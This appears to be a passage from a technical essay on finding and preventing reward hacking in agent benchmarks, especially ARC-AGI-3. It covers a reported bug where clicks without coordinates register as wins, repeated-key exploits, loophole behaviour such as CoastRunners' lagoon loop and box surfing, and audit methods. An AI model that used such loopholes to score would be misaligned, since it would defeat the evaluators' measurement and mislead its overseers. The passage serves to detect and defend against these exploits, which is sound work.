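where $A(s)$ is the set of available actions and $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. $P$ is 1 in a winning state and 0 in a losing one. If the graph is incomplete, counting every unexplored state as a loss gives a lower bound, and counting every one as a win gives an upper bound. For the first level of a game called ls20, the chance is exactly 1 in 355. That is 28 times the limit, but the foundation accepts lucky wins on tutorial levels.

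A random agent can also test the scoring. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark based on behavioural experiments, ran ten sessions on each of ten tasks with a script that pressed random valid keys. After an early run, *CogArena* tightened two measures, replaced one and dropped another because random responses passed them too easily. In the final run, the script's pass rate was below half on every measure. A limit of half is much looser than one of 1 in 10,000.

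### Are the public ARC-AGI-3 games trivial?

Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, claims that all 25 public games yield to strategies that need no intelligence. He is an independent researcher, and he sorts the games as follows:

| Claimed winning strategy | Games |
|---|---|
| One action, without looking | 10 |
| A click, once the agent has seen what clicking does | 5 |
| One key pressed at least 30 times | 1 |
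| Varied exploration | 1 |
| One action repeated 50 to 200 times | 8 |

He also reports a bug in 18 of the games. A click without coordinates causes an error in the game engine, and the software around the engine then reports a win. He confirmed this only on a local copy of the toolkit, version 0.9.8.

Liew tried all 399 sequences of up to three actions on the 19 games his own agent hadn't solved. A single click won four games, and none of the sequences won the other 15. The search treated a click as one action, although a click has 4,096 possible targets. He later found the longer repetitions. He did not run these strategies on the private games or confirm the bug on the competition server.

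The one-action wins are almost certainly not real. Each game has at least six levels, and in the sample game in ARC Prize's documentation, the player goes through the levels in order and wins only after clearing the last. One ordinary action can't clear six levels. All ten games also appear to be among the 18 with the bug. Liew's random agent took 200 actions in each of the 25 games and won none, which would be very surprising if one ordinary click could win several of them.

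The long repetitions are harder to judge. People needed between 350 and 1,843 actions to finish these eight games, so a script that finishes one with 50 to 200 presses of a single key would be far more efficient than a person. Perhaps the presses used up the player's moves or lives, and Liew's script counted the end of the game as a win. In ls20, where he reports a win after 129 presses, the player has three lives. A replay showing how many levels the script completed would confirm whether it won.

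Even in Liew's table, six games needed an agent that varied its actions or looked at their results. Other research suggests that good exploration matters on the public games. The agent in *OPINE-World* (2026) cleared 141 of the 183 levels in these games with its full exploration method, 115 without it, and 106 when random exploration replaced it. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent with GPT-5.5 completed 15 of the 25 games.

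No one seems to have published a reply to Liew or an independent confirmation of the bug. The ARC Prize (2026) changelog lists one later version of the toolkit, 0.9.9, and its only listed change concerns error logs. The developers could still have fixed the bug elsewhere, for example in the game engine.

Liew concludes that only the private games can test exploration properly. The foundation similarly never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard, but for a different reason. It released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human play.

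### Looking for flaws on purpose

Liew's bug could be real even if the foundation ran its tests, because a random agent that always sends valid coordinates would never trigger the error. Random agents also almost never repeat one action for long. With five keys, the chance of pressing a given key 50 times in a row is about 1 in $10^{35}$, so a level could meet the 1 in 10,000 limit and still be solved by a script that holds down one key.

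Simple scripts can test for this with little effort. Pressing each of five keys 200 times takes 1,000 actions per game, and clicking every cell once from the starting position takes 4,096 clicks plus resets. The held random actions from the section on random sampling are a useful compromise. With the same distribution of durations, an agent with five keys starts a run of at least 50 presses of a given key about once every 400 choices.

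The designer should also send inputs that no sensible player would send, such as missing coordinates, coordinates outside the grid, and actions after the game has ended, and check that none of them counts as progress. ARC Prize's documentation requires both coordinates to be between 0 and 63, but the designer still needs to test whether the software enforces this. In March 2026, the developers fixed a fault in how scores were updated when a command arrived after the game ended.

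Larger environments need testers that seek out new states. In *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (2022), Lu, Georgescu and Verwey used Go-Explore's archive to look for places where a player falls through the floor or gets stuck in a wall. With parallel agents on one machine, they covered a 1.5 by 1.5 kilometre game world within ten hours. Their method covered many more states than curiosity-driven agents did. A rapidly-exploring random tree can also work if the tester has a useful measure of distance between states.

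High state coverage doesn't guarantee that the tester will notice a flaw. A program can easily detect a character below the floor, but it can't detect a wrong score unless someone has given it the right one. Covering every position can also miss flaws that depend on what the agent is carrying or did earlier. For example, a tester in NetHack could visit every square near the Oracle without ever eating the yellow mold.

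### Watching and limiting the agent during training

During training, the designer should log at least one measure of the intended task that isn't part of the reward. In CoastRunners, this could be the share of episodes in which the racing boat finishes the course. A rising score with a falling finishing rate would have exposed the lagoon loop early. If the designer adds this measure to the reward or uses it to choose between many versions of the agent, it becomes another target the agent can satisfy in the wrong way.

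When reward jumps suddenly, the attempts just before and after the jump are worth inspecting. The jump alone isn't evidence of a loophole, because the first legitimate success under a sparse reward also causes one. An agent can also learn to exploit some loopholes gradually, as with the boat's loop, without a jump in reward.

The designer can also limit what an agent may touch while exploring, which helped reduce exploits in the Reward Hacking Benchmark. A scoring rule can limit the damage from an exploit, as the 1.15 cap in ARC-AGI-3's formula does. On a level where people need 20 actions, the cap reduces the score for a two-action exploit from 100 times to 1.32 times that of a player who matches the baseline, but the exploit still counts as a success.

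### Constrained reinforcement learning

Some limits are hard to enforce with a simple block, for example because an action is harmful only in certain situations. *Constrained reinforcement learning* gives such actions a cost that is separate from the reward. The agent's task becomes

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \leq d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost per episode, and $d$ is the limit. A common method puts a price $\lambda$ on the cost:

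1. Train the agent for a while on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
2. Measure the average cost per episode, $\hat J_C$.
3. Change the price to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat J_C - d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and repeat.

The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose a loophole earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, while honest work earns 0.4 on average and has a cost of 0. With a cost limit of $d = 0.1$, the best policy that meets the constraint uses the loophole in 10% of episodes, for an average reward of 0.46. An agent that maximises reward will use the loophole as often as the limit allows, which means 10,000 violations in 100,000 episodes.

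More violations can happen while the agent is still learning. The penalty often starts at zero, and the agent usually learns that an action is a violation by taking it. Suppose the agent uses the loophole in 800 of its first 1,000 episodes and in only 180 of the next 9,000. Its average over all of training is 0.098, which meets the limit, even though most of the violations came early. This may be acceptable in a simulator. If one violation could break a robot or delete someone's files, the designer should make the action impossible instead.

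Setting $d$ to zero means that no cost is allowed, but the agent still violates the constraint while it is learning. The constraint also covers only what the designer has assigned a cost to, and no designer would have thought to assign one to eating a yellow mold.

### Checking the finished solution

After training, the designer can correct a suspected flaw and run the agent again. Klissarov and colleagues did this for the Oracle task by counting only successes without hallucination. If nobody knows where the flaw is, varying the starting positions, layout or timing may reveal it. The designer should run the trained policy under these changes rather than replay its old actions, because a fixed sequence of actions can fail merely because it is brittle. The designer can also run a known legitimate solution as a control. If that fails too, the correction has probably broken the task.

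A held-out test uses tasks or measures that the developers did not use while building the agent. This matters even when the tasks look new to the agent. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) hid the names of the public ARC-AGI-3 games from its agents, but two of the models came out after the games were public and could still have recognised a game from its screens. According to ARC Prize, one prize-winner in the ARC-AGI-3 contest also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score.

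Someone should read the highest-scoring attempts, because exploiting a loophole often scores higher than solving the task as intended. They should also read a random sample of successful attempts to catch loopholes that score the same as intended solutions. If 5% of successes use a loophole, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 60 has a 5% chance.

These checks need repeating as agents improve. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) explains that some flaws in a benchmark appear only once agents are capable enough to find shortcuts or to solve tasks in ways the grader didn't expect. In the second case, the grader marks a correct solution as a failure, so an audit should include failures as well as successes.

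### One example, from alarm to verdict

Liew's own agent is a good test case. It uses a language model with half a billion parameters, and it won the public game FT09 in all eight of its repeated runs on the full public set.

1. **The alarm.** The agent solved FT09 with one action in early tests, at a time when the best frontier models scored below 1% on the official games. Its usual score of 0.2116 on the 25 games is also suspicious. This is exactly what four wins with the highest possible level score would give, $4 \times 1.3225 / 25$. Under the official rules, no game can count for more than 1, so even four perfect games would give only 0.16.
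2. **Read the attempt.** The agent's first action was a click. In all four runs for which Liew describes the log, an error appeared immediately before the win.
3. **Check the progress.** The game's response includes the number of levels completed and the number needed to win. If FT09 has six levels and the click really cleared the first, the agent should get at most 1/21 of the score for the game, or 4.8%.
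4. **Reproduce the suspected flaw.** Liew sent a click without coordinates and got a win in FT09 and 17 other games.
5. **Correct the environment and try again.** The corrected version should reject incomplete clicks and treat any internal error as a failure. The test should use the same toolkit and game versions, because 15 of the public games changed on 14 April 2026, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) shows. FT09 was not one of them.

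Liew's paper covers the alarm, the log and the reproduction, but it doesn't include a level count for the winning click or a replay in a corrected version. Liew says that none of his agent's results used the bug, but also that he hasn't confirmed how the agent won FT09. The agent most likely triggered the bug by accident, in which case the win shouldn't count. If a click with valid coordinates cleared a level in the corrected version, the win would instead be a lucky one on a tutorial level, which the designers allow.

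### What restrictions can cost

Every restriction can also remove good solutions that nobody expected. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge against the champion Lee Sedol. Players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line, and some observers thought the operator had made a mistake. The move was legal and helped AlphaGo win, but a filter against moves that no expert would play would have blocked it.

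The designer should fix the flaw itself where possible, instead of banning behaviour that looks strange. Rejecting clicks without coordinates does no harm, because no legitimate solution needs them. Removing the ramps from OpenAI's hide-and-seek game would have stopped box surfing, but it would also have prevented agents from using ramps legitimately to climb over walls.

The cap on ARC-AGI-3 scores hides differences in efficiency between solutions that reach it. On a level where people need 20 actions, a legitimate solution with 5 actions scores the same as one with 17. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in one run and earned the maximum score on 62% of those levels.
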